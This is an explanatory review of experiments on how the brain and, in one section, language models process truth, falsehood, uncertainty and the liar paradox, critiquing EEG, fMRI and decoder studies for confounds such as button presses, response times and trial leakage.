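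Nine of the students already knew the paradox, and they tended to show a smaller N400 to liar sentences, though not significantly (*p* = 0.14). When prior knowledge was taken into account, the difference between liar and true sentences was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The paper attributes this to having nine fewer people in the sample. But the reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 28, fit an analysis of all 30 students, so a smaller sample can't explain the weaker result.

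### The authors' replies

Rudnicki and Łukowski anticipate several of these objections. They claim only that the brain reacts to the liar sentence as it does to false sentences, not that the liar sentence is false. They accept that the N400 depends on what a reader believes and expects. If a child grew up being told that the Sun is a planet, "The Sun is a star" would produce the larger N400. They describe the link between the N400 and perceived falsehood as their interpretation.

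The researchers think the paradox itself did not cause the response, because it appears only when someone reasons from "true" to "false" and back again, and 400 milliseconds is too short for that. Since everyone knows the word "false", they argue, the response must have occurred because the word was unexpected. They infer that readers expect a self-referential sentence to end in "true", and that Buridan's principle explains why. They cite Daniel Gilbert's evidence that people accept statements by default as further support.

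The point about timing is reasonable, but it weakens the main conclusion. If the response occurs too early to reflect a paradox, it may also occur too early to reflect a verdict of "false", particularly since Wiswede and colleagues found signs of a verdict only after 500 milliseconds. The remaining finding is that readers expected "false" less than "true", which common phrases could explain without Buridan's principle. It is also unclear why the principle would lead anyone to expect the word "true". On Buridan's early view, "The Sun is a star" also asserts its own truth, yet nobody reading it expects the word "true" to come next.

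No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. *The Liar Without Relativism* (Mankowitz, 2023) discusses the experimenters' description of their account as relativist, which is a question about theories of truth rather than the recordings.

### Contradiction without self-reference

In a related experiment, *Contradictory Reasoning Network* (2014), Porcaro, Medaglia and colleagues recorded EEG from 11 Italian speakers and fMRI from 13, eight of whom took part in both. The volunteers read 140 pairs of sentences and said whether the second contradicted the first. After "All swans are white", for example, "Some swans are black" was a contradiction and "Some swans are white" was not. They were told to ignore whether the sentences were true, which in principle separates contradiction from falsehood.

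The EEG responses to the two kinds of pair differed about 0.3 seconds after the second sentence appeared, which the researchers attributed to the change of words. A later difference, at about 1.2 seconds, seemed to come from the right inferior frontal gyrus. fMRI showed more activity for contradictions in nearly the same place and in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Both fMRI clusters were smaller than the minimum size the researchers had set in advance. The frontal cluster became significant when they searched only a 5-millimetre sphere around the source estimated from the EEG (*p* = 0.008 after correction). The researchers suggest that the frontal activity reflects "intellectual surprise".

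Other explanations are at least as plausible. In the example pairs, the contradictory conclusion introduces a new adjective and the other conclusion repeats the old one, so the brain may have responded to the change of word. Volunteers could also have done the task by checking whether the adjective changed. Porcaro and colleagues looked for this shortcut by comparing the four quarters of the session and found no sign that people had changed their strategy, but this comparison would not detect someone who used the shortcut from the beginning.

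The button presses are another confound. Volunteers used the right hand for "contradictory" and the left for "non-contradictory", and the fMRI analysis timed each trial from the response. The caudate nucleus helps to control movement, so its activity may have reflected the hand movement more than the contradiction.

None of the sentences referred to itself, so the experiment can't show how people process a liar sentence. But if people need about a second to notice that "Some swans are black" contradicts the previous sentence, a response to the paradox in L would probably also come long after the N400. Rudnicki and Łukowski left the screen blank for at least a second after each last word. They mention that the waves for both false and paradoxical sentences stayed more negative after the N400, but they did not test this later period.

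### Liar sentences in language models

Two papers from 2026 examined how language models handle sentences of this kind. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested the model Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles. The statements included "This sentence is false" and a non-paradoxical counterpart, "The previous sentence is false". The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and was right 55.3% of the time. It overused the "paradoxical" label, applying it to 58 statements, including 31 of the 32 real paradoxes but also 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

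Lee then trained linear probes on the model's activations just before it answered. The best one separated coherent statements from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, where guessing gives 0.5). Lee kept all five versions of each puzzle together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so no probe was tested on a reworded version of a puzzle it was trained on. Classifiers that used only the words or the length of the statement reached at most 0.54.

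The probe may still have learned something other than coherence. Lee wrote all the coherent statements as control counterparts to the puzzles, and the two sets may differ in style. The probe also grouped the liar sentence with square circles and the ship of Theseus, so its success doesn't show whether the model represents the liar sentence as false, paradoxical or just strange.

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, separated paradox from circularity. For example, speaker A might say that B's statement is true, B that C's is false, and C that A's is false and B's is true. The references form a circle, as with L, but the only consistent solution is that A and B are right and C is wrong. Bae wrote 56 circular systems with a single solution and paired each with a version in which fixed values replaced the references that closed the loop. The second version had the same solution, but a reader could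 reach it step by step.

Four open models often reported contradictions that did not exist. On average, they called the circular systems inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the twins, and they were 32% accurate on the circular systems and 72% accurate on the twins. The error was about as common when the puzzles described switches that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false, so the words "true" and "false" did not cause it. The EEG experiment lacked a control of this kind.

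Bae also read the answers from the models' activations, using a direction along which true and false statements separate. Bae fitted this "truth direction" to simple arithmetic statements. Its AUROC for separating true answers from false ones was between 0.69 and 0.85 for the twins, depending on the model, but between 0.44 and 0.51 for the circular systems, which is no better than guessing.

Another of Bae's comparisons is evidence against the idea that the models report a contradiction because they have failed to settle on a truth value. The truth direction worked well for twins whose answer followed in a single step, but was weak and inconsistent for twins that needed two to four steps. The gap in false reports of contradiction was nevertheless 31.0 points in both groups. This analysis covers only systems with one correct answer, so it does not show on which side of a truth direction the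 liar sentence would fall.

### Separating false, unexpected and paradoxical

A better experiment would end both paradoxical and ordinary sentences with the same word. Compound sentences, which also appear in the philosophical literature on the liar, make this possible. "This sentence is false and in German" is false rather than paradoxical, because it is in English. "This sentence is false or in English" is true for the same reason. Swapping "English" and "German" turns both into liar sentences. The table shows where a larger brain response should appear under three hypotheses about what the response tracks.

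| Sentence | Status | If it tracks falsehood, with liar sentences perceived as false | If it tracks an unexpected last word | If it tracks paradox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence is false and in English | Paradoxical | Large | Small | Large |
| This sentence is false and in German | False | Large | Large | Small |
| This sentence is false or in English | True | Small | Small | Small |
| This sentence is false or in German | Paradoxical | Large | Large | Large |

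The predictions for an unexpected last word assume that readers find "English" the more natural ending for an English sentence. Researchers could check this by asking other people to complete the sentences. They could also shift this expectation by adding filler sentences that mostly end in one word or the other. If readers do not perceive liar sentences as false, a response that tracks falsehood should be large only in the second row.

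Replacing "false" with "true" throughout would be a further control. The second and third sentences would keep their truth values, and the other two would become truthtellers. A response that appeared for the liar sentences but not for the truthtellers would reflect the contradiction, not just the lack of a settled truth value.

Liar sentences are hard to work out, so volunteers would need practice and a few seconds for each one. They should judge every sentence true, false or neither, and the hand used for each answer should switch between blocks. The analysis would have to extend well beyond the N400, to at least two seconds after the last word, and compare the recordings with each person's own judgements as well as with the logical status of the sentences.

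## Accepting, rejecting and being unsure: evidence from fMRI

Students who read the liar sentence could call it true, false or neither. Readers of ordinary sentences often need a third answer too, because they don't know whether the sentence is true. Given the sentence "Bolivia has a larger economy than Ethiopia", a person may lean towards "true" without much confidence. Leaning and confidence can vary separately, but the first fMRI study of belief recorded both with one set of three buttons.

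If volunteers choose between "definitely true", "possibly true", "possibly false" and "definitely false", a researcher can study acceptance by comparing both "true" answers with both "false" answers, and certainty by comparing both "definitely" answers with both "possibly" answers. A researcher who records only "true" or "false" can mistake certainty for acceptance. For example, if volunteers are sure of 80% of their "true" answers but only 50% of their "false" ones, a brain region that responds only to certainty will respond more strongly to "true" answers on average.

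Most of these studies call a "true" answer "belief" and a "false" answer "disbelief", although they record a judgement that takes a few seconds.

### Descartes, Spinoza and Gilbert

Descartes and Spinoza disagreed about how people accept and reject ideas. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that the intellect presents a complete thought and the will then assents to it or dissents from it in a separate act. In what psychologists now call the Spinozan theory, as summarised by the philosopher Justin Steinberg, people at first accept whatever they understand, and rejecting it comes later and takes more effort. Someone who reads "The Sun is a planet" would therefore believe it briefly before rejecting it. A reader interrupted before that rejection would still believe the sentence on the Spinozan theory, but would be undecided on Descartes' view.

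The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested this prediction in the early 1990s. In the best-known experiment, people read invented definitions of words in the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star", and learned after each one whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted them and they had to press a key. In a later test, the interruptions led people to mistake more of the false statements for true ones, but did little harm to their memory of the true statements. Gilbert took this as evidence that the interruptions had stopped people from undoing an initial belief.

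Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, explain that this conclusion may not follow, because people who have forgotten whether a statement was true have to guess, and may favour "true". Suppose they remember 60% of the labels without interruption and 30% with it, equally for true and false statements, and guess "true" 80% of the time when they don't remember. Interruption then lowers their score on true statements only from 92% to 86%, but lowers their score on false statements from 68% to 44%. This looks like Gilbert's result, even though interruption impaired memory equally for true and false statements.

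Nadarevic and Bell used a statistical model that estimates memory and guessing separately. They showed 208 people 60 claims about fictitious brands, most with a badge marking them as true or false. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 62% for "true" and 66% for "false". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 61% and 57%. Neither difference was significant, which supports Descartes' view that people label truths as well as falsehoods. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 15 percentage points, and a memory test given minutes later might not reveal a belief that lasted half a second.

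Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This difference is hard to explain if people accept everything they understand.

### Fourteen people and seven kinds of statement

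Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007) describe *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* as the first attempt to study belief at the level of the brain. Fourteen adults each judged about 300 short statements in a scanner, pressing a button for "true", "false" or "undecidable". The statements were mathematical, geographical, autobiographical, religious, ethical, semantic or factual. Some, such as "You have brown hair", were true for one person and false for another. The volunteers later reviewed their answers, and the researchers discarded any that were mistaken.

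The signal was higher for "true" answers than for "false" ones in only one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The researchers found similar patterns when they analysed the ethical and mathematical statements separately. The signal was higher for "false" answers in several areas, including the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. For "undecidable" answers, the signal was higher in the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface above the fibres joining the brain's two halves, and lower in the caudate.

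Volunteers took 3.26 seconds on average to answer "true", 3.70 to answer "false" and 3.66 to answer "undecidable". Harris and colleagues argue that mental effort is unlikely to explain their results, because "false" and "undecidable" answers took about equally long but produced different brain activity. That argument is fair for those two answers, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between "true" and "false", whose average times differed by almost half a second.

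Another problem is that the buttons didn't record how confident volunteers were, so someone who was 60% sure of a statement and someone who was 100% sure could both press "true". "Undecidable" also covered different situations. Harris and colleagues ask whether not knowing if your mother was slightly taller than her grandmother is the same as not knowing if you saw an even number of cars last week. They accept that their experiment can't answer this.

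### Christians and nonbelievers

Two years later, Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, compared 15 committed Christians with 15 nonbelievers. They wrote the statements in groups of four:

- The Biblical God really exists.
- The Biblical God is a myth.
- Santa Claus really exists.
- Santa Claus is a myth.

The two groups should agree about Santa Claus and disagree about God. The disagreement removes many of the confounds in the EEG experiments, because the same religious sentence is in the "true" condition for one group and the "false" condition for the other. A difference in word length, familiarity or association therefore can't explain a result that both groups share.

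The vmPFC again showed a higher signal for "true" answers, in both groups and for both kinds of statement. The two groups accepted opposite religious statements, so the effect can't depend on what those statements said. The response of the ventral striatum, a deep structure often linked to reward, did depend on content. It was stronger for statements that contradicted Christian doctrine, whether Christians were rejecting them or nonbelievers were accepting them.

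The researchers also reduced the problem of certainty, though they did not measure certainty in the scanner. They tested the statements online, with about 5,000 respondents for each, and kept only those that people reliably believed or disbelieved strongly. They also dropped seven volunteers whose answers didn't fit their declared views, including a self-described nonbeliever who agreed with 43% of the Christian statements.

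The researchers' control for response time was weaker. "False" answers took a quarter of a second longer than "true" ones, and they added response time to their statistical model. But the term they added accounts only for variation among answers of the same kind, so the average difference in response time between "true" and "false" answers remains in the contrast.

### Rating certainty separately

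*The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs* (Howlett and Paulus, 2015) used the four-answer method. Fourteen adults read 56 statements introduced by "I believe" and chose "Definitely", "Possibly", "Possibly Not" or "Not at all". Half of the statements were testable, such as "Hamsters are more common as pets than Turtles", and half were not, such as "There is life after death".

No region responded more when people accepted a statement than when they rejected it. But the caudate, parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and several other areas were more active when people were certain that a statement was true or false, and no region was more active when they were unsure. The insula was more active when people were certain about untestable statements but less active when they were certain about testable ones.

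The absence of a vmPFC effect is weak evidence against Harris's finding. Volunteers rejected only 36% of the statements, about 20 each. The researchers also chose obscure testable statements so that people would not remember the answer. Hardly anyone knows whether the temperature in El Paso was 45 degrees on 15 September 2000, so many "acceptances" must have been guesses. Some of the positive results are fragile too. The anterior cingulate cluster that responded to rejection was seven voxels, the minimum the researchers had set.

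Gerchen, Glock and colleagues (2024) made two further changes in *The truth is in there*. Their 30 volunteers read each statement before judging it, so the researchers could analyse reading and deciding separately. The volunteers also had to choose between "true" and "false" and then rate how certain they were. The statements concerned facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition.

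In the vmPFC, the signal dropped further for statements that people rejected than for those they accepted, most clearly while they were deciding. Uncertainty was associated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which is higher on the same inner surface. Gerchen and colleagues propose that belief involves two factors, one running from false to true and the other from uncertain to certain. They connect the second factor to the philosopher Alexander Bain's 1859 claim that the real opposite of belief is doubt.

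*Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to statements about people. Each of the 27 volunteers judged 120 statements, such as "Merkel is lazy", which combined 40 adjectives with three subjects: the volunteer, a close friend or relative, and the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. The words appeared one by one, and the adjective stayed on the screen for three to four and a half seconds before volunteers could answer. They then chose yes or no and rated their certainty from 0 to 100%. The researchers randomly assigned "yes" to the left or right button, so volunteers could decide on their answer while reading but could not prepare the finger movement.

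Across all three subjects, the vmPFC signal was again higher for statements that people accepted, and the dmPFC signal was higher when they were less certain.

### What replicated

The table compares the five experiments. "Anterior cingulate" covers a large area, so entries with this name need not refer to the same spot.

| Experiment | People | More signal for "true" | More signal for "false" | Certainty |
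|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues (2007) | 14 | vmPFC | Left inferior frontal gyrus, anterior insula, anterior cingulate, superior parietal lobule | Unsure: anterior cingulate. Sure: caudate |
| Harris and colleagues (2009) | 30 | vmPFC, left superior frontal gyrus, lateral occipital cortex | Superior frontal sulcus, cortex beside the central sulcus | Not compared |
| Howlett and Paulus | 14 | None | Anterior cingulate, precuneus and some visual areas | Unsure: none. Sure: caudate, medial prefrontal cortex and others |
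| Gerchen and colleagues | 30 | vmPFC, dorsolateral prefrontal, left superior parietal and left frontopolar cortex | Anterior temporal lobe, amygdala | Unsure: dmPFC. Sure: anterior cingulate |
| Bruns and colleagues | 27 | vmPFC, anterior cingulate | None while reading, dmPFC while deciding | Unsure: dmPFC |

The vmPFC effect appeared in four of the five experiments, from two research groups. Its location was fairly consistent, with the strongest point in Harris's 2009 data only about 12 millimetres from the strongest point in Bruns's.

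Certainty alone probably can't explain why the vmPFC responded more to "true" than to "false" in both experiments. Bruns's volunteers were surer of their "true" answers than of their "false" ones, at 75% and 70% on average. But Bruns and colleagues report that Gerchen's participants were surer of their "false" answers, perhaps because they firmly rejected the conspiracy theories and superstitions. If vmPFC activity depended only on certainty, it should have been higher for "false" in Gerchen's experiment.

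The areas that respond more to "false" show no such consistency. Bruns and colleagues found only the dmPFC, during the decision, and suspect that its activity reflected people's lower certainty about the statements they rejected. One of the areas in Harris's 2009 data lies in cortex that handles movement and touch, so the button press may have caused its activity.

The link between uncertainty and the dmPFC has appeared repeatedly, though mainly in work from one research group. In *Neural Convergence of Graded Belief and Binary Belief Uncertainty*, 29 people rated how strongly they believed 16 conspiracy theories, and dmPFC activity was again higher when their ratings implied more uncertainty. Harris's 2007 data offer partial support, since the activity for "undecidable" answers extended into frontal areas next to the anterior cingulate. Howlett and Paulus instead found more medial prefrontal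 activity for certainty, but the peak of that cluster was about 4.5 centimetres from Bruns's peak for uncertainty, so the two results probably concern different areas.

The timing of the vmPFC effect did not replicate. Gerchen and colleagues found it mostly while people were deciding, but Bruns and colleagues found it only while people were reading. Bruns and colleagues suggest that their statements were so short that volunteers had made up their minds before the question appeared. This is plausible, because three seconds is probably long enough to judge a statement like "I am lazy", but it is an explanation after the fact. Researchers could test it by showing the same volunteers both short and long statements.

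In Bruns's data, the vmPFC effect was significant for statements about the volunteers themselves, but not for statements about their friends or Merkel taken separately. This doesn't establish that the effect is specific to the self. Each analysis used only a third of the statements, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and a direct test found no significant difference between the three kinds of statement. However, Bruns and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with Chinese and Danish volunteers in which beliefs about oneself produced more vmPFC activity than beliefs about a celebrity.

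The vmPFC might also be responding to pleasantness. People tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves and reject unflattering ones, and other studies link the vmPFC with reward and positive views of oneself. Bruns and colleagues did not measure how positive each adjective was, so they can't tell whether the vmPFC responded to participants judging an adjective true or to the adjective being pleasant. Pleasantness fits Harris's statements about Santa Claus less well.

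### A smaller drop

The vmPFC is more active when people rest than when they work on a demanding task. The reports of all four experiments that found the effect attribute it to a larger drop for "false" answers, so it is misleading to say that belief "activates" the region. For example, if the signal falls by 0.10% from its resting level for "true" answers and by 0.25% for "false" ones, the contrast is −0.10 − (−0.25) = +0.15%, which is positive although the signal fell both times.

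The drop might be larger for "false" answers simply because rejecting a statement is harder. Harris's volunteers took longer to answer "false" in both experiments. In Howlett and Paulus's experiment, neither response times nor the vmPFC signal differed reliably between answers. But Harris's "undecidable" answers took as long as "false" ones, so if difficulty explained the drop, they should have lowered the signal too. Harris and colleagues report a lower signal for them in the caudate but not in the vmPFC, though with 14 people they could have missed an effect there.

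The negated robin sentences would be a good test, because people are slower to accept the true one than to reject the false one. The signal should fall further for the true sentence if effort causes the drop, and further for the false one if rejection does.

Harris and colleagues suggest another interpretation, that people may find true statements more rewarding or more relevant to themselves. A different theory is that the prefrontal cortex marks ideas as doubtful. *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2012) tested this theory in patients with damage to the vmPFC.

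### Do false statements disgust people?

The abstract of *Functional neuroimaging of belief, disbelief, and uncertainty* ends by suggesting that false propositions "may actually disgust us". Harris and colleagues based this on activity in the anterior insula, which was greater when volunteers rejected statements. Other researchers had found activity there when people tasted things or felt pain or disgust.

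This kind of argument is called reverse inference. An experiment on disgust starts with a known mental state and shows that the insula is active. Reverse inference starts with insula activity and concludes that the person was disgusted. How strong the conclusion is depends on how often the insula is active without disgust, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

*P*(disgust | insula active) = *P*(insula active | disgust) × *P*(disgust) / *P*(insula active)

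Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experimental tasks disgust the volunteers, and that the insula is active in 80% of those 100 tasks and in 30% of the other 900. It is then active in 80 tasks with disgust and 270 without, so the probability of disgust given insula activity is 80/350, or about 23%. That is more than double the initial probability of 10%, but disgust is still unlikely. If the insula were active in only 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 80/125, or 64%.

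These rates are invented, but the real insula is clearly not specific to disgust. Howlett and Paulus cite work linking it to risk, uncertainty and sensing the body's internal state. In their data, the insula responded to certainty about untestable claims, which they compare to a "gut feeling". In Harris's 2009 data, it responded more to religious statements than to nonreligious ones. The starting probability also matters, and it seems low for a statement like "Santa Claus really exists".

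The original finding has not held up well either. In their 2009 study, Harris and colleagues found a stronger insula response to rejected statements only when they relaxed their statistical threshold. They also acknowledge that activity in a brain region can't by itself reliably reveal a mental state unless the region is selective for that state. A more direct test would be to ask volunteers how disgusting they find each statement, or to train a decoder on responses to disgusting smells and see whether it also picks out rejected statements.

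### Spinoza in the scanner

Harris and colleagues took the faster "true" answers in their first experiment as support for Spinoza, but people were slower to accept negated sentences, which complicates this. A defender of Spinoza could reply that readers of "A robin is not a tree" first accept that a robin is a tree and then have to undo that. But Descartes' view can also explain the response times, since people may find it easier to check a statement that matches what they remember.

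Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, tested the theory with a game in which people did not have to judge written statements. They led 70 people to believe that something was hidden in a certain place (for example, a dog in the upper right corner), to want it to be there, or merely to think of it being there. The right inferior frontal gyrus was more active when people thought of something being in a place without believing it was there, whether or not they wanted it to be. Bernhard and colleagues interpret this activity as the suppression of a belief that would otherwise form automatically.

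The experiment has the advantages of being much larger than the others and controlling what people believe, but the interpretation is another reverse inference. The same region was more active in Nieuwland's experiment when people read false sentences, and Porcaro and colleagues found activity there when people noticed contradictions. The region might respond whenever people have to keep an idea apart from what they take to be true. Descartes' view also allows for that, because it doesn't imply that thinking without believing is effortless.

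Braun, Yeshurun and Shetreet (2025), in *Shared disbelief and shared belief*, told listeners before each story whether the speaker was lying or telling the truth. Listeners leaned towards belief when they rated the stories afterwards, which Braun and colleagues take as support for the idea that people believe by default. Brain activity rose and fell more similarly among people who believed a story, and also among people who disbelieved it, but in different parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active at rest and include the vmPFC. Disbelief may therefore involve hearing the story differently from the start. The simplest version of the Spinozan theory predicts instead that disbelievers would first process the story as believers do and reject it later.

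## Predicting a single judgement from brain recordings

In four of the five fMRI experiments on belief, the vmPFC signal was higher on average for statements that people accepted. A decoder, however, has to determine whether one person has just accepted one statement. The press release for Harris's first experiment, *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, raised the hope that neuroimaging might one day distinguish belief, disbelief and uncertainty reliably and in real time.

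As with EEG voltages, a clear average difference may be of little use for predicting a single judgement. Suppose that accepting a statement raises everyone's vmPFC signal by 0.15 percentage points, that a single reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that 14 volunteers each accept 90 statements and reject 90. The group difference is then a convincing one, at nearly four times its standard error. Within one volunteer, the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so about two of the 14 would show a difference in the opposite direction by chance. For a single statement, the best guess from the vmPFC signal would be right 53% of the time.

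Combining many voxels helps predict a single judgement, and a decoder can also learn a pattern specific to one person, which a group contrast would miss. *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) therefore examines separately whether a decoder can detect recognition on individual trials and whether the evidence is consistent across people. Both questions apply to belief, but training and testing a decoder within each person answers only the first.

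### How Douglas and colleagues built their decoders

Douglas and colleagues used the task from Harris's first experiment. They began with independent component analysis, which treats a recording as a mixture of hidden sources, much as two microphones in a room pick up different blends of two voices. In matrix form,

*D* = *MA*

where *D* is the recording, *A* holds the sources and *M* holds the weights that mix them. The method looks for weights that make the sources as statistically independent as possible. It does this without using the "believe" and "disbelieve" labels. Multiplying new data by the inverse of *M* then gives the activity of the same sources on test trials.

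For fMRI, each component is a map of voxels with a time course. The researchers turned each map into a mask, averaged the signal inside it, and took the value when the blood response should peak. In a 2011 analysis, they had compared six classifiers, adding components until the gain in accuracy no longer justified the extra complexity. About six components were enough, so about six numbers represented each trial.

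For EEG, the 256 electrodes gave 256 components. The researchers sampled these at two moments, one when power was highest for belief relative to disbelief and one when the reverse was true. They chose the moments using only data from volunteers other than the one being decoded. They then ranked the features and added them one at a time.

The researchers trained and tested each classifier on one person's data, using ten-fold cross-validation. They tuned each classifier with a second, nested round of cross-validation inside the nine training folds, so that the test trials did not influence the settings.

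Fourteen people took part in the fMRI experiment in the 2013 paper and 23 in the EEG experiment. The analysis excludes the ten EEG participants who read the statements one word at a time, leaving 13. The table shows the average accuracies.

| Classifier | How it decides | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes | 80.8% | 85.9% |
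| Bayesian (naive Bayes for fMRI, Bayes net for EEG) | Combines the probabilities suggested by each feature | 91% | 87.7% |
| J48 decision tree | Asks a chain of questions about single features | 84% | 88.7% |
| K-star | Compares the trial with stored examples | 80% | Not reported |
| AdaBoost | Takes a weighted vote of many weak rules | Not reported | 92.6% |

In the EEG experiment, people answered "believe" to 45.6% of the statements, so always predicting "disbelieve" would have scored about 54%. Decoders that used a single frequency band instead of components scored between 66.1% for delta (0.1 to 4 cycles per second) and 78.8% for gamma (20 to 45 cycles per second). Decoding from all five bands together scored 82.3%.

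These are very high numbers for single judgements. They may be right, but several features of the experiment could have raised them.

### Neighbouring trials

Because answers overlapped in the slow fMRI signal, the researchers kept only answers that occurred in runs of two or more identical answers. They then assigned the remaining trials to folds at random, so most test trials had close neighbours in the training data, usually with the same label.

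The size of the problem is easiest to see with coin flips. Suppose that "believe" and "disbelieve" are equally likely and that each answer is independent of the last. Copying the previous answer is then right half the time. Now drop every run of length one:

1. The remaining runs have an average length of three.
2. In each run, every trial after the first matches the one before it. That makes two correct copies on average.
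3. The first trial of a run matches the previous kept trial only if an odd number of single answers has been dropped in between. The chance of this is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.
4. Copying the preceding kept label is therefore right (2 + 1/3)/3 = 7/9 of the time, or 78%.

This score requires no information about belief. If the volunteers' answers had been coin flips, the researchers would have lost a quarter of their trials, but they lost about a third, so the answers probably alternated slightly more often than chance. Allowing for this lowers the score only to about 77%.

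A decoder isn't given the order of the trials, but the recordings could still contain information about which trials were close together in time. Readings taken a few seconds apart share the tail of the same blood response, and any slow drift in the scanner or shift of the head. A classifier that matched a test trial to the most similar training trial would then often assign it the label of a neighbouring trial.

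The calculation shows how large such a leak could be, but it doesn't show that one occurred. The scores are some evidence against it. K-star compares trials with stored examples, so it should benefit most from neighbours, yet it had the lowest accuracy. Naive Bayes had the highest, and it is poorly suited to memorising individual trials from six numbers.

Overlap causes a second problem that doesn't depend on leakage. If a volunteer rejects two statements in quick succession, the recording for the second also contains the response to the first. The decoder then receives some signal from both judgements, and the filter guarantees that they agree. Nobody could apply such a filter in practice, because it requires knowing the judgements in advance.

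The paper describes this filter only for fMRI, so it can't explain the EEG scores, which were mostly higher.

### Timing, fingers and faces

The EEG decoder could also have used differences in timing. On average, the most informative moment came 578 milliseconds earlier for belief than for disbelief. A decoder that samples both moments might detect how far a person has got with a statement. At the earlier moment, someone about to accept the statement may have finished reading it, while someone about to reject it may still be going over it.

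Response time alone would probably not be enough to reach 86% accuracy, though. Harris's volunteers took only 0.44 seconds longer to answer "false" than "true". If response times within each group had a standard deviation of one second, guesses based on response time would be right about 59% of the time. Reaching 86% would require a standard deviation of about 0.2 seconds, which is implausibly small for statements that ranged from sums to ethics.

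The decoders may also have relied on movement. Douglas and colleagues randomised which key meant "believe", but they don't report changing the keys during a session. If each person's keys stayed the same, a decoder trained on that person could still distinguish the judgements by which finger the person used. The right precentral gyrus, which controls movement on the left side of the body, was one of the regions that contributed to the fMRI decision trees but not to the ordinary contrast.

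Facial muscles might also contribute to the EEG. *The face of illusory truth* used electrodes on people's faces and found that their facial reactions to repeated statements predicted whether they would judge them true. Electrical activity from these muscles reaches the scalp and interferes especially with high-frequency recordings, including the gamma band, which was Douglas's best single band. Douglas's team removed blinks and eye movements but describes no separate step for removing muscle activity.

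### Holding out more than single trials

Four changes to the test would distinguish between these explanations. Holding out whole scanning runs would keep trials neighbouring the test trials out of the training data. Testing on new people would rule out anything peculiar to one person's anatomy or key assignment. Testing on new topics would show whether the decoder depends on content. Matching the response times of "true" and "false" answers would remove speed as a clue.

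The first change matters in ordinary fMRI decoding too. *Comparison of multivariate classifiers and response normalizations for pattern-information fMRI* (Misaki, Kim and colleagues, 2010) decoded the category of objects people were looking at, and found it harder to generalise to new runs than to new pictures. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, an EEG study of attention, kept each of a session's six blocks together for the same reason. Its decoders distinguished three states (on task, mind wandering and mind blank) with a median balanced accuracy of 46%, against a chance level of 37%. Accuracy exceeded 60% for some people and was at chance for others.

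To test a decoder on new topics, researchers could hold out one of Douglas's subject categories at a time. They could also use the 120 health headlines from *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility*, which cover several subjects, including vaccines and vitamins. Those headlines had already been rated for truth and pleasantness, so researchers could check whether a decoder merely detects pleasantness, in which case it should fail on unpleasant truths.

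Yang, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Using fMRI to decode true thoughts independent of intention to conceal*, dealt with the problem of movement. They asked common-knowledge questions, such as whether the Statue of Liberty is in Beijing. According to an earlier report on the project, *Decoding subjectively correct "Yes/No" thoughts in the human brain* (2013), volunteers in the second experiment waited eight seconds after the question disappeared before answering. The meaning of the two buttons changed at random from trial to trial, so volunteers could not prepare a finger movement while thinking of the answer. The wait also reduced the overlap between trials.

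The researchers chose brain regions using ten people in a first experiment, then trained a new decoder for each person in the second. Median accuracies in the three best regions were 82.5%, 77.5% and 79.5%, but these came from averages of 18 trials. If the noise was independent and the test patterns were also averages, a single trial would have √18, or about 4.2, times as much noise, and an accuracy of 80% would fall to roughly 58%. This rough estimate is far below Douglas's scores. It is encouraging that the regions worked on new people, but each decoder was tested only on the person it was trained on. The researchers also held out two trials at a time rather than whole runs.

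### Predicting the answers of new people

In *What to Believe?*, Kwasniewicz, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) did test their decoder on new people. They taught male students who knew no Japanese three written characters, for "eye", "mouth" and "mountain". The students then saw these characters and others they had not learned, each with a proposed translation, and had three and a half seconds to say whether the translation was true.

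The researchers estimated the activity of different brain areas from the EEG and used up to five areas at a time. To avoid leakage, they chose the areas and the time window using only the training group's data. Accuracy in the held-out people was 70% for known characters, 79% for unknown characters with a one-word translation and 74% for unknown characters with a longer explanation.

These figures probably don't refer to single judgements. The method uses event-related potentials, which are normally averages, and the results seem to be based on one average per person for each answer. For known characters, the test group had 27 people, which would give 54 averages. Classifying 38 of these correctly would match the published accuracy of 70%. The other published scores also fit, with 20 of the 27 "true" averages identified (74%) and 20 of 29 "true" predictions correct (69%). With only 54 cases,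 the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 58% to 82%.

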